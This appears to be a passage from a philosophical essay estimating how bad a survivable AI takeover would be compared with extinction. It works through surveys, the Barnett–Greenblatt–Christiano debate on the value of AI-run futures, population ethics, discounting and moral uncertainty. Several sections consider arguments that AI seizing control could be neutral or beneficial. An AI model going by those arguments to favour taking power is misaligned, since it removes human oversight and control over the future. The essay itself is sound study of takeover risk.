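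The 1961 poll of Americans seems to be weak evidence about *h*, because its origin is uncertain and preferring communism was hardly a respectable opinion at the time. Taken literally, it implies that most Americans might have put *h* at 0.5 or more. Among the British who answered, about three in five preferred communism. The large number who refused to answer may be the most informative result, since it suggests that many people have no settled view of how bad subjugation would be compared with death.

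### From human rulers to AI rulers

All of this evidence concerns governments run by people. An AI regime would differ from them in some ways that raise *h* and others that lower it. Human dictatorships are often corrupt, violent and incompetent, and on average they are worse than democracies at preventing early deaths. Part of what people would pay to avoid dictatorship presumably reflects a wish to avoid bad government, but an AI regime might run hospitals and power grids extremely well. In that case *h* could be lower than the surveys suggest, or even negative if life became longer and more comfortable.

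However, human rulers die, lose wars and sometimes face revolutions, so the societies without free elections that Adserà and colleagues described could still regain them. People might find living without control much harder to bear if they knew that no one would ever regain it. The surveys also don't cover life in a shelter after AIs have destroyed the biosphere, which would be worse than life under almost any political system, for reasons mostly unrelated to politics.

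Who the rulers are seems to matter as well. In Ukraine, ethnic Russians objected less strongly than ethnic Ukrainians to a Russian-controlled government. Perhaps people who already like and trust AI systems would mind AI rule less, but nearly everyone might feel they were living under an occupying power.

Preferences can also differ from wellbeing. Bostrom, discussing when people should want superintelligence, notes that they may misjudge their own interests, care about future generations, or give the answer that sounds respectable. Someone could demand a large sum to give up elections and then be about as happy without them. If only the quality of daily life counts, a mild AI regime might have an *h* close to zero, but *h* could be substantial, even when everyone is comfortable, if people's wishes about how their society is run count too.

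If the American survey did transfer, with *h* between 0.31 and 0.54, the expected loss under Greenblatt's forecast would be between 6.6% and 7.8%, instead of 5.1%. Deaths would account for most of the loss in any takeover that killed more than 24% of people at the lower value of *h*, or more than 35% at the higher one. If a takeover killed only 5%, survivor harm would be almost six times the loss from deaths even at the lower value.

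## How much a future run by AI would be worth

For a longtermist, what the AIs do with the rest of the universe matters far more than how they treat survivors. A loss weight close to 1 usually assumes that the AIs' share would be worth nothing, and that humans would have done something good with it. Without those assumptions, and leaving out the survivors' tiny share, the loss weight compares two civilisations:

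*w* = 1 − (value of the AI-run future ÷ expected value of the human-run future)

Let the best possible future be worth 1 and a universe with nobody in it 0. Suppose a future in which humans keep control would be worth 0.3 on average, and the chance of takeover is again 10%.

| Value of the AI-run future | *w* | Expected loss, as a share of the human-run future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 6.7% |
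| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| −0.1 | 1.33 | 13.3% |

At −0.1, the AI-run future would contain more bad than good, so an empty universe would be better. The AIs could also do better than humans. If they achieved 0.4, *w* would be −0.33, and a takeover would be an improvement.

Once the AIs' share is worth something, the loss weight depends heavily on how good the human-run future would be. An AI-run future worth 0.1 has a loss weight of 0.67 if the human-run future would be worth 0.3, but 0.9 if it would be worth 1, the value of the best possible future.

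The formula fails if the human-run future is worse than nothing. If a human-run future is worth −0.1 and an AI-run future −0.2, the formula gives a *w* of −1, which looks like a large gain even though the AI-run future is worse. In that case one has to compare the two values directly.

### Would unaligned AIs create anything of value?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible and don't mind who has it, have no clear reason to prefer human control. If AIs are conscious, or if satisfying preferences is good in itself, a civilisation of AIs that get what they want could contain a lot of value, even if they don't want what humans want.

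The AIs' lives might have value even if their goals were strange. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious machines that enjoy making paperclips, and he doesn't consider a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch much more worthy than an AI's desire for a paperclip. He also doubts that real AIs would have such strange goals, since they learn from human writing and would probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable.

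The argument depends on unaligned AIs having a decent chance of being conscious. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Barnett takes this as a sign that consciousness isn't rare. He adds that most theories explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information, which a machine could copy. But octopuses and humans are both animals with nervous systems, so the example is weak evidence about computers.

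Some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, which could still be a reason to prefer aligned AIs, but Barnett replies that very few do. People usually create other conscious creatures to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. They also like to leave nature alone, while unaligned AIs might cover a nature reserve with data centres full of happy minds. Aligned AIs could make a small number of humans extremely rich, and a utilitarian might prefer a much larger population of AIs, each with less wealth.

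Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI with human preferences could be good, bad or roughly neutral. He accepts that people with some other moral views have an obvious reason to want aligned AI, including those who want the human species to continue for its own sake and those who care mainly about people alive now or in the near future. He sympathizes with utilitarianism and with concern for the living, but rejects the attachment to the species as speciesist. He thinks human extinction would be bad mostly because everyone alive would die, and that this wouldn't be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades.

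(Someone who cared only about the survival of the species might not mind survivable loss of control very much, since a few thousand people on a reserve would be enough to preserve it.)

Greenblatt replied that Barnett was wrong about where most of the value would come from. He expects almost all of it to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create good lives, and very little as a side effect of economic activity. His reason is that a given amount of computing power could produce far more value if someone designed it for that purpose. So he thinks the value of the future depends mostly on how much of the universe's resources would go to those who want to use them this way.

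Greenblatt thinks humans would do fairly well, even if most of them stayed selfish. If 90% of people wanted status and 10% wanted to do as much good as possible with computing power, the majority might spend their money on land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, and the minority could buy most of the remaining galaxies cheaply. People would also have a very long time to think, with advisers much smarter than they are, and he expects thoughtful humans to move towards views like his. He expects less agreement from AIs, whose training may leave them with messy and peculiar values.

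Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons creates as much value as one that makes somebody else happy. This is true for each happy being, but Greenblatt's point was about how many happy beings there would be. A selfish population has little reason to create trillions more, so it would leave most of the possible value unrealised. Barnett also asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to reflect and become altruistic. Training might make AIs more altruistic than people, since developers try to select for altruism and evolution largely selected for selfishness.

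In Greenblatt's argument, the loss weight *w* depends on what share of resources humans and AIs would each devote to creating good lives, and on how good each would be at it. If humans devoted 10% and AIs 1%, and both were equally good at it, *w* would be 0.9. But Greenblatt thinks that two groups who both want to create good experiences could easily differ by a factor of 100 in how much good they get from the same computing power. If the AIs were 100 times worse by our standards, *w* would be 0.999, and if they were ten times better, it would be 0. Nobody knows any of these figures, and Greenblatt said he was not trying to make the full case for human control in that discussion.

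Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought it "pretty wild" to expect unknown AI values to serve utilitarianism better than humans would, since some humans are already utilitarians. He proposed a toy model with a million possible sets of values, all using human moral concepts. Humans and AIs each hold a random selection of these sets, except that the human selection is certain to include Shah's own values.

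Suppose each selection contains 1,000 sets of values, which divide the resources equally. Humans then give Shah's values one thousandth of the universe. The AIs have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding his values, so on average they give those values one millionth. By his standards, *w* is 0.999.

However, this assumes that every other set of values is worth nothing to him. If a universe devoted to any of the others were worth a tenth as much as one devoted to his own, the human-run future would be worth 0.1009 and the AI-run future 0.1000, so *w* would fall to about 0.01. The toy model is therefore a good argument for human control only if futures devoted to slightly different values are almost worthless. Many people in AI safety believe this, but Barnett has good reason to ask for an argument.

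### Choosing a successor

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs people would be right to hand the universe to. He warned that an AI may be conscious and deserve kind treatment without having goals that anyone else should want it to achieve. He thinks the goals matter much more for the long-run future, since an AI that controls the galaxies will fill them with whatever it wants.

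Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is as accurate as comparing them to humanity's children, as optimists often do. If AIs are like corporations, the universe might end up with an automated PepsiCo that maximises some strange equivalent of profit. Like Greenblatt, he doubts that much value would arise by accident. Even if the things an AI made happened to be conscious, he would expect little value from them, because nobody would be trying to make their lives good.

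Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90% of an aligned future, so a good successor has a loss weight of 0.1 or less. That is a high standard, though he believes some unaligned AIs would meet it.

In Christiano's main example, which is deliberately far-fetched, people simulate the evolution of life on an Earth-like planet until intelligent beings appear, test whether they are kind, and hand them control of the real world. Christiano finds it hard to say why such beings would be worse than humans, since a difference such as coming from a planet 10% smaller than ours hardly seems to matter. Present-day AI developers don't produce minds this way, so the example shows at most that a good successor is possible.

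Forced to guess, Christiano said that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, which corresponds to a *w* of 0.75. He added that more thought could move the 25% down to 0 or up to more than 90%, so *w* could be anywhere from below 0.1 to 1. Because this range is so wide, the guess is more useful for showing his uncertainty than for estimating *w*.

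He still strongly prefers aligned AI, even to an unaligned AI that would probably be good, because people who keep control can take their time and hand it over later. One of Barnett's critics made the same point. Barnett answered that keeping humans in charge favours whatever humans happen to value, so it is not a neutral way to wait. He also said that while people wait, they will die and their descendants will replace them, so the present generation gives up control either way. Greenblatt added that the option to hand over control later is valuable only if humanity would use it sensibly.

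### How well would humans do?

In his *Better Futures* essays (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that a future under human control could easily fall far short of its potential. He separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. A society could be rich, free and peaceful and still lose most of the possible value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or using distant galaxies badly.

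The value of the future may work like a product of several factors. If people had to get five things right and managed 80% on each, they would achieve about 33% of the value of the best possible future (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), though they would probably think they were doing very well.

If humans would achieve 0.3 of the value of the best possible future, their own mistakes could lose more value than an AI takeover. A 10% chance of takeover by AIs that create nothing of value is an expected loss of 0.03 (10% of 0.3). In the other 90% of cases, humans fall 0.7 short of the best possible future, which is an expected loss of 0.63 (90% of 0.7). A longtermist who believed these numbers would care about how well humans make decisions at least as much as about whether humans or AIs are in control.

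Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, describes how distrust of AI values tends to extend to other humans' values. Someone who thinks a small difference in values could ruin an AI-run universe should also worry about a universe run by their neighbour. People who rely on the fragility of value to justify a high *w* therefore have to explain why differences in values between humans are less damaging.

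A participant in another online discussion guessed that, by his own standards, a future controlled by humanity in general would be worth about two thirds as much as one he controlled himself, and a future controlled by AI about a ninth as much. These guesses put *w* at 1 − (1/9 ÷ 2/3), or about 0.83. He called the numbers "incredibly unconfident", but they illustrate how someone can distrust other humans and still consider a takeover very bad.

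Mistreatment of AIs could lower the value of the human-run future much further. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep those systems from threatening humanity while also avoiding mistreating them. A civilisation could succeed at alignment but depend on the labour of trillions of conscious minds whose interests it ignored. An AI regime might treat its own workers just as badly, though, so this is a reason to doubt the value of both futures.

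### Extinction by AI and extinction by disease

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the galaxies empty, whereas AIs that did so would still have them. On an impersonal view, which counts value equally whoever has it, the loss then depends on what the AIs make of them. (The pandemic row assumes that no other civilisation ever takes humanity's place.)

| Cause of extinction | What follows | Value that follows | *w* |
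|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Nobody | 0 | 1 |
| AI | A somewhat worthwhile AI civilisation | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| AI | A civilisation as good as ours | 0.3 | 0 |
| AI | A civilisation with more bad than good | −0.1 | 1.33 |

The people who died would have lost just as much in every row. Barnett objects when longtermists apply Bostrom's case for reducing extinction risk directly to AI, because that case treats extinction as the loss of a cosmic civilisation, while AI may replace human civilisation with another one.

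If the AIs' civilisation is worth 0.1, a takeover has a loss weight of about 0.67 whether or not anyone survives it. With a 10% chance of takeover, the longtermist expected loss is then 6.7% instead of about 10%.

If there are aliens, an AI takeover could be a greater loss than human extinction in a pandemic. After a pandemic, another civilisation might eventually settle the empty galaxies, whereas expanding AIs would get there first. Suppose that aliens would achieve a value of 0.1 on average. The pandemic would then have a loss weight of 0.67, and AIs that created nothing of value would have a weight of 1. One of Christiano's readers concluded that if morally valuable aliens could probably exist within reach, an expansionist AI with no moral value would be much worse than nuclear self-destruction. The reader may be right, but this makes nuclear war less worrying only to someone who is very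 confident that such aliens exist.

### Futures worse than an empty universe

A future run by AI could have negative value even if the AI weren't cruel. Pain seems to have evolved as a simple way to guide behaviour, and another of Christiano's readers, who had co-written a paper on the risk of suffering on a huge scale, thought AIs might arrive at the same method. A superintelligence could build vast numbers of worker programs that suffer because suffering makes them efficient, and if it didn't care about them, it would have no reason to look for a kinder design.

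A commenter on Barnett's argument suggested that an intelligent worker may not need pain because it can see what will harm it, but thought that fear and stress might still be useful and common. How many programs would suffer also depends on what suffering requires. An indifferent AI might accidentally create astronomical numbers of victims if a simple algorithm can suffer, but hardly any if suffering requires a complicated model of oneself.

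Small chances of extreme outcomes can dominate the average. Suppose that an AI-run future has a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 35% chance of matching the human-run future at 0.3, and a 5% chance of being as bad as the best possible future is good:

0.60 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.055

This gives a *w* of about 0.82. Some people think the worst experiences are much worse than the best ones are good. The participant who guessed a ninth thought they were perhaps five times as bad for the same amount of computing power. Changing −1 to −5 lowers the average to −0.145 and raises *w* to 1.48, even though 95% of the possible outcomes are no worse than an empty universe.

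He doubted the extreme cases were likely. An AI that made minds suffer as a by-product would produce much less suffering than one that tried to maximize it, and he saw no strong reason for an AI to have that goal. Another participant thought the expected value of misaligned AI was negative, partly because he gave some weight to ethical views that prioritize preventing suffering. They therefore disagreed about ethics as well as about AI, so they could not determine whether *w* is above or below 1 from better forecasts alone.

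A human-run future could also contain suffering on this scale. People already keep farm animals in terrible conditions because it makes meat cheaper, and AIs that obeyed people who cared only about humans might ignore the suffering of every other mind. This risk would lower the denominator too. If a human-run future had the same 5% chance of being worth −1 and was otherwise worth 0.3, its expected value would be 0.235. With the AI-run future at 0.055, *w* would then be about 0.77 instead of 0.82.

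### What evidence would change the estimate

Evidence that advanced AIs were conscious would usually lower *w*, provided their lives were good. But whether AIs are conscious might not settle whether they matter morally. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration, according to Qureshi and Wiblin's summary of a December 2025 interview with him.

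Asking AIs whether they feel anything is a poor test, because systems that learn from human writing can describe joy or pain fluently either way. Christiano also worried that developers would soon be able to optimise AIs to seem sympathetic, so the most PepsiCo-like system might be better than people at seeming human. Evidence about how the systems work internally would be more convincing, but only to people who already agreed on which internal processes produce consciousness.

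Evidence about what AIs want would probably change *w* more, especially evidence about whether they would make real sacrifices for other minds and whether they would want more minds to exist. Greenblatt expects current training methods to produce AIs that care about outcomes in the world and not about their own experiences. If so, Barnett's civilisation of machines that enjoy getting what they want would be less likely, although satisfying the machines' preferences might still have value on some moral views.

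Researchers could test some of this on existing systems, for instance by checking whether a model's preferences stay the same when it has time to reflect or thinks nobody is watching. But *w* describes AIs that have taken over. Greenblatt pointed out that we should ask what values training gives to AIs *conditional* on their seizing power. Any such AI would have acted against its developers' intentions, so at least one important part of its training would have failed. That AI could be quite unlike a well-behaved model in a laboratory.

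We have a longer record of human behavior than of AI behavior, but it covers only a few thousand years on one planet, when people had neither superhuman advisers nor the power to create new kinds of minds. Greenblatt expects human preferences to change far more in the next 10 million years than they did in the last 2,000. If he is right, surveys of what people want today are weak evidence about what their descendants would do with a galaxy.

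## How much weight future generations receive

An estimate of loss depends on what humans or AIs would do with the galaxies only if later generations count. The future weight, *N*, measures how much they count relative to the remaining lives of people alive today. Someone who counts only the living sets *N* at 0, and a longtermist sets it in the millions or far higher, but many values in between are possible.

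One formula covers the whole range. For a takeover that leaves survivors, let *s* be the share of later generations' value that disappears. Then:

*w* = (*d* + *N* × *s*) ÷ (1 + *N*)

The living lose *d* of something worth 1, later generations lose *s* of something worth *N*, and the total at stake is 1 + *N*. Extinction destroys all of it, so its loss weight is 1 whatever *N* is. With Greenblatt's *d* of 0.35 and an *s* of 0.99, the results are:

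| *N* | *w* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1 billion | 0.99 |

The loss weight reaches 0.9 once *N* is about 6, which at today's population corresponds to about 240 years of human history after the people now alive have died. The conclusion that survival without control is nearly as bad as extinction therefore doesn't depend on Bostrom's 10²³ people.

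### Discounting and the risk of extinction

To put a number on *N*, suppose that the population stays constant and that everyone alive today lives for exactly 40 more years. The value of those 40 years then belongs to the living, and the value of everything afterwards belongs to later generations. If years count for less the further away they are, at a constant rate ρ, then:

*N* = 1 ÷ (e^(40ρ) − 1)

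Here ρ can be a discount rate, a yearly chance that humanity dies out, or the two added together.

At a discount rate of 3%, the next 40 years are worth about 23.3 of today's years, and all later years together are worth about 10. That gives an *N* of 0.43 and a *w* of 0.54. Even if humanity lasted forever, later generations would count for less than half as much as the living. At 7%, the higher of the two rates that US agencies use for regulations, *N* is 0.06 and *w* is 0.39.

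These figures are a little low because they treat everyone now alive as dying at the same time. If 2.5% of those now alive die each year and newborns replace them, later generations make up more of the population in the near future. At 3%, *N* then rises to 0.83 and *w* to 0.64.

If we instead apply no discounting but assume a 20% risk of extinction every century, humanity can expect to last about 448 more years. People alive today get 38 of those years (slightly under 40, since extinction might come early), and later generations get the other 410. *N* is then about 10.7 and *w* about 0.94.

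So even a high extinction risk lowers *N* much less than a modest discount rate does. Without discounting, later generations would count for less than the living only if extinction risk exceeded about 82% per century. But a 3% annual discount rate applied to lives makes a death a century from now matter about a twentieth as much as a death today. That would be hard to justify to the person who dies. If we expect future people to be richer, we have a reason to discount money that goes to them, but that isn't a reason to discount their lives.

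### If humanity stays on Earth

The figure of 0.94 combines inconsistent assumptions. Its *N* comes from a forecast in which humanity has a few centuries left and never grows, but its *s* of 0.99 is based on survivors losing the galaxies. If people would have stayed on Earth anyway, they don't lose the galaxies, and *s* depends on how well their descendants live under AI.

If AI rule removes 31% of the value of each life, the lower estimate from the American survey about free elections, and the population soon recovers from the takeover, the living lose 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.31, or about 0.55, and later generations lose 0.31. Counting only the living, *w* is 0.55. With an *N* of 10.7, it falls to 0.33. Giving weight to future generations makes this takeover look less bad relative to extinction, because most of the people counted are born after the takeover deaths.

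Someone could still defend an *s* of 0.99 for a permanently Earth-bound future. The AIs might keep 80 million people on a reserve instead of eight billion, leave people with lives barely worth living, or let humanity die out much sooner than it otherwise would. Each of these is a separate prediction about what the AIs would do. A large *N* makes *w* depend almost entirely on whether these predictions are true, but it doesn't make any of them more likely.

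### Killing 99% of people and killing everyone

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued for a large *N* by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so he reasoned that history so far may be a tiny fraction of civilisation's possible history.

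Under the formula, Parfit's conclusion doesn't require a large *N*. If the survivors eventually rebuild, the 99% war destroys about 0.99 of the value of the remaining lives of people now alive. Killing the last 1% destroys another 0.01 plus *N*. The second loss is larger whenever *N* is above 0.98, so anyone who expects humanity to last another 80 years at its present size, and who doesn't discount the future, should agree with him.

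His argument depends on the survivors having a future of their own, though. In a survivable loss of control they don't, and the two cases come out in opposite orders depending on who counts. Take an *N* of 25 million, which is a billion years at today's population:

| Catastrophe | *w* if *N* = 0 | *w* if *N* = 25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills 99%, full recovery takes 10,000 years | 0.99 | 0.00001 |
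| AI takeover kills nobody, *s* = 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

Parfit thought two different groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost future happiness. Others think the sum of happiness has little value and care about the highest achievements in science, art and justice, most of which are probably still to come. This second group might be less upset by a takeover if the AIs continued science and art, but it is harder to see how humanity could keep moving towards a just worldwide community under rulers that nobody can remove.

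### Do people who are never born lose anything?

On a person-affecting view, the billion years that humanity would not live through may not count at all. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Melinda Roberts (2025) defends a version of this idea against the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who considers human extinction the worst practically possible outcome.

McMahan discusses Jonathan Glover's thought experiment about a pill that makes every living person as well off as they could be but also infertile, so that they are the last generation. In Roberts's illustration, their wellbeing rises from 8 to 10. McMahan thinks it would be worse if everyone took the pill. Since the pill benefits every existing person, he concludes that the people who would never be born must matter for their own sakes.

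Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter, and even that existing with a good life would benefit them. But she points out that a person can matter even if some of their losses don't. On the principle she defends, a loss counts against a future only if the person who suffers it exists in that future. The people who are never born don't exist in the pill future, so their loss doesn't make that future worse.

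McMahan replies with an argument from parity. Nearly everyone agrees that creating a miserable child is bad because of what happens to the child. By the same reasoning, he thinks, creating a happy child should be good. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists in the world where she suffers, whereas the happy child doesn't exist in the world where she misses out.

This seems to be a real difference and not an excuse, but they disagree about whether it matters morally. Someone who shares McMahan's reaction to the pill could take that reaction as evidence that the difference doesn't matter morally.

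Under Roberts's principle, a takeover that most people survive can, oddly, count as a greater loss than extinction. People born under AI rule exist, so their losses can count, but the losses of people who never exist because of extinction cannot. Let the remaining lives of everyone now alive have a total value of 1. Suppose a takeover kills 35% of these people, and the one generation born afterward has lives bad enough to total −1. If those bad lives count, the loss is 1.35, compared with 1 for extinction.

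If the descendants' lives are worth living but worse than ours, person-affecting views face what Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. A takeover would change who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, probably none of the people alive would have existed if humans had kept control, so AI rule isn't worse for them than human control would have been.

Parfit thought this showed that we can't explain what is wrong with such outcomes by pointing to victims. His example was a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later, killing people who would never have been born under the safer policy. In a talk, he defended the No-Difference view, that such deaths are no less bad because the policy is worse for nobody. He had once suggested hiding the problem from officials who decide on nuclear energy, since they would be more likely to decide well if they wrongly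 believed that the policy was against the victims' interests.

Roberts's principle may avoid this problem because it allows a comparison with any future that could have happened, not just one under human control. A girl born under AI rule may be worse off than she would have been if the same AIs had given her more freedom, and that loss could count against the future she lives in. But the loss depends on how the AIs treat her and would disappear if they treated her as well as they could, so it can't explain why losing control is bad in itself.

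Adding up the value of all lives leads to problems too. If extra good lives always add value, then some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. One can avoid it by limiting how much value more people can add, but he thought there can be no such limit on the badness of suffering. A large enough future with ten billion good lives for every bad one could then be worse than no future. He spent much of his book looking for a theory that avoids all these results and admitted that he hadn't found one. This should make people wary of insisting that *N* is exactly 0, or of trusting a calculation that puts it at a trillion.

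### How long would human control last?

Longtermists often combine a high estimate of existential risk with an enormous estimate of the future's value. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that these estimates are hard to reconcile. In *High risk, low reward*, he calculates that if the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, as in the earlier example, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At a 0.1% risk per century, it would be worth almost a thousand.

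He also calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, say from 20% to 18%. The cut is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is high or low, because humanity faces the original risk again in the next century. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth century in the sequence is worth ten times as much as the first, the cut is worth half a century at a 20% risk and 500 centuries at a 0.02% risk. Pessimism about risk therefore weakens the longtermist case for reducing it.

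Longtermists' best reply is that the danger is temporary. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the value falls back to a tenth of a century. Thorstad sees little reason to expect a short dangerous period, because the risk is high as a result of people inventing more powerful technology, and they will presumably continue.

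He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority capable of managing the risks. A misaligned AI might do this too. Suppose that AI rule cut the extinction risk from 20% to 1% per century and halved the value of each life. Later generations could then expect about 24 times as many years of life in total, each worth half as much, so a takeover would multiply the value of their lives by about 12. Longtermists who expect a constant 20% risk under human control would have to call this an enormous improvement. To avoid that conclusion, they need to argue either that humans would also make themselves safe or that AI rulers wouldn't keep people alive for so long.

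In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises a calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom reasons that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction is larger than it sounds, because the 10¹⁶ lives would be spread over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% per century. No policy adopted today is likely to keep it that low.

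Another mistake is to ignore other dangers. One published model implies that a $250 billion programme against engineered pandemics would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad puts the cost at $50 to $200 when he adds a 20% total risk per century, because many of the people the programme saves from a pandemic would die of something else. Other dangers reduce the value of preventing an AI takeover in the same way.

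These arguments can reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe by many orders of magnitude. They hardly affect the loss weight, because they reduce the value lost in extinction as well as the value lost in a takeover. With a 20% risk per century, *w* is still 0.94 if *s* is 0.99. Thorstad models only extinction, partly because he thinks that on many views little value would remain after other existential catastrophes, so he doesn't challenge a high *s* either.

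Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether anyone can predictably change the far future. People would have to be able to make an important change more likely, and the change would have to last. The alternative would also have to last, because otherwise the same improvement would happen anyway. For example, a later war might destroy a civilisation that someone saved, or another intelligent species might evolve to replace one that they failed to save.

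Survivable loss of control is permanent by definition, but human control might not last either way. If people avoided a takeover this decade but lost control in the same way 200 years later, only the generations in between would lose anything from the earlier takeover. *N* would then be 4 (160 years divided by 40) and *w* about 0.86. If they lost control after 50 years instead, *N* would be 0.25 and *w* about 0.48. Someone who thinks a takeover is inevitable should therefore worry less about far-future generations and more about who dies.

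Tarsney's working example is a project to make it more likely that the reachable universe contains an intelligent civilisation. An AI takeover might not change that probability, so applying his model to takeovers would require a different goal, such as a civilisation that humans control.

Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case is fairly robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it relies heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. The average value of *N* can also depend heavily on a tiny probability. If *N* is almost certainly 0.43 but has a one-in-a-million chance of being a trillion, its average is about a million. That average gives a *w* of 0.99, even though the loss weight is almost certainly 0.54.

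### What people think when someone asks them

The survey that Shulman and Thornley cite on attitudes to extinction was a test of Parfit's guess about what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people in Britain to rank no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Those who ranked the three in the expected order then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%. Other participants saw altered versions, and an American sample repeated the experiment:

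| Version | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

If the survivors recover fully, the 80% catastrophe is a loss of 0.8, and killing everyone adds 0.2 + *N*. Anyone whose *N* is above 0.6 should then judge extinction uniquely bad. Taken literally, the answers of more than three quarters of the British participants who saw no prompt imply that all of later history matters less than the next 25 years or so. It seems more likely that they weren't thinking about later history. Schubert and colleagues similarly conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect what comes afterwards.

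The 50% is probably better evidence of considered opinion than the 23%, since the reminder told people only that humanity could recover if some people survived, but not if everyone died. The 77% depends on a promise of utopia, which nobody can make. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 of 28 called extinction uniquely bad without any prompt, so the judgment doesn't depend only on what the question brings to mind.

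None of the versions describes survivors who can never recover, so the experiment gives a rough idea of *N* but no information about *s*. The sterilisation version comes closest to a bloodless takeover because nobody dies. More than half of the British participants still thought the larger difference was between no catastrophe and the sterilisation of 80% of people. A separate American sample rated whether the world is better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

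Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that about two thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within 100 years would be bad, while 7% to 9% thought it would be good. One American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight public priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% for prevention to deserve top priority.

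That threshold is hard to reconcile with a large *N*. But when Coleman and colleagues first asked people about a risk to a city of a million, the median threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%, while their priorities between extinction and other problems hardly changed. People may not base their choices on the numbers they give, so it is risky to infer from those numbers how much weight they put on future generations.

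### Acting without knowing the right weight

Many people will find both sides of these arguments partly convincing and still have to make decisions. One way to decide is to average over moral views, weighting each by how likely one thinks it is to be right. Someone who is 90% confident that only the living count and 10% confident that *N* is a billion would have an average *N* of 100 million and a *w* of 0.99.

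The view they mostly reject determines the result, and it would do so even if they gave it a one-in-a-million chance, because *N* would still average 1,000. To bring *w* down to 0.5, they would have to give that view a chance below about one in three billion, and hardly anyone can claim to be that sure about population ethics.

*Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* uses an imaginary argument to show how the number of possible future people can dominate a moral choice. Everyone who exists or ever could exist is standing in one crowd, and the living make up less than 0.001% of it. You could prevent perhaps 10,000 early deaths among the living, or you could reduce extinction risk by one part in 100 million, which would help about 100 million members of the crowd. If you think there is even a 1% chance that you should choose based on what benefits the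 whole crowd, you have a hundred times as much reason to reduce extinction risk.

One could instead average the loss weights, so that each view has the same amount to lose in an extinction. The person above would then have a loss weight of 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.41, instead of 0.99. Neither scale is obviously correct. The living have the same value on both views, which is a reason to measure everything in that unit, as the first method does. But that method also gives more influence to views on which more is at stake, and someone can always invent a view with higher stakes.

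A *moral parliament* is meant to limit this advantage. In this imagined assembly, each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility, here 90 for the present generation and 10 for the longtermists, and the delegates bargain over what to do. The longtermists can't win just by saying that trillions of lives are at stake. They can give way on issues they care less about in return for help with existential risk, and since they care about little else, they could offer a lot. The other 90 might agree to measures that barely affect people alive today, such as extra checks before an AI system receives powers that nobody could take back, but refuse to postpone cures for decades.

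The parliament produces decisions, so it can't supply the loss weight missing from an expected-loss calculation. Its decisions also depend on its rules. The 90 don't need to bargain if a simple majority can pass anything, but the 10 can block almost anything if every proposal needs near-unanimous support. In that case, the result depends on what happens when the delegates fail to agree.

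## Which decisions depend on the choice of account

People who disagree about how bad it would be to survive without control could still favor the same actions. If they usually did, nobody would have to settle the loss weight before acting. Greenblatt makes this kind of claim about forecasts of deaths, and Shulman and Thornley make one about government policy.

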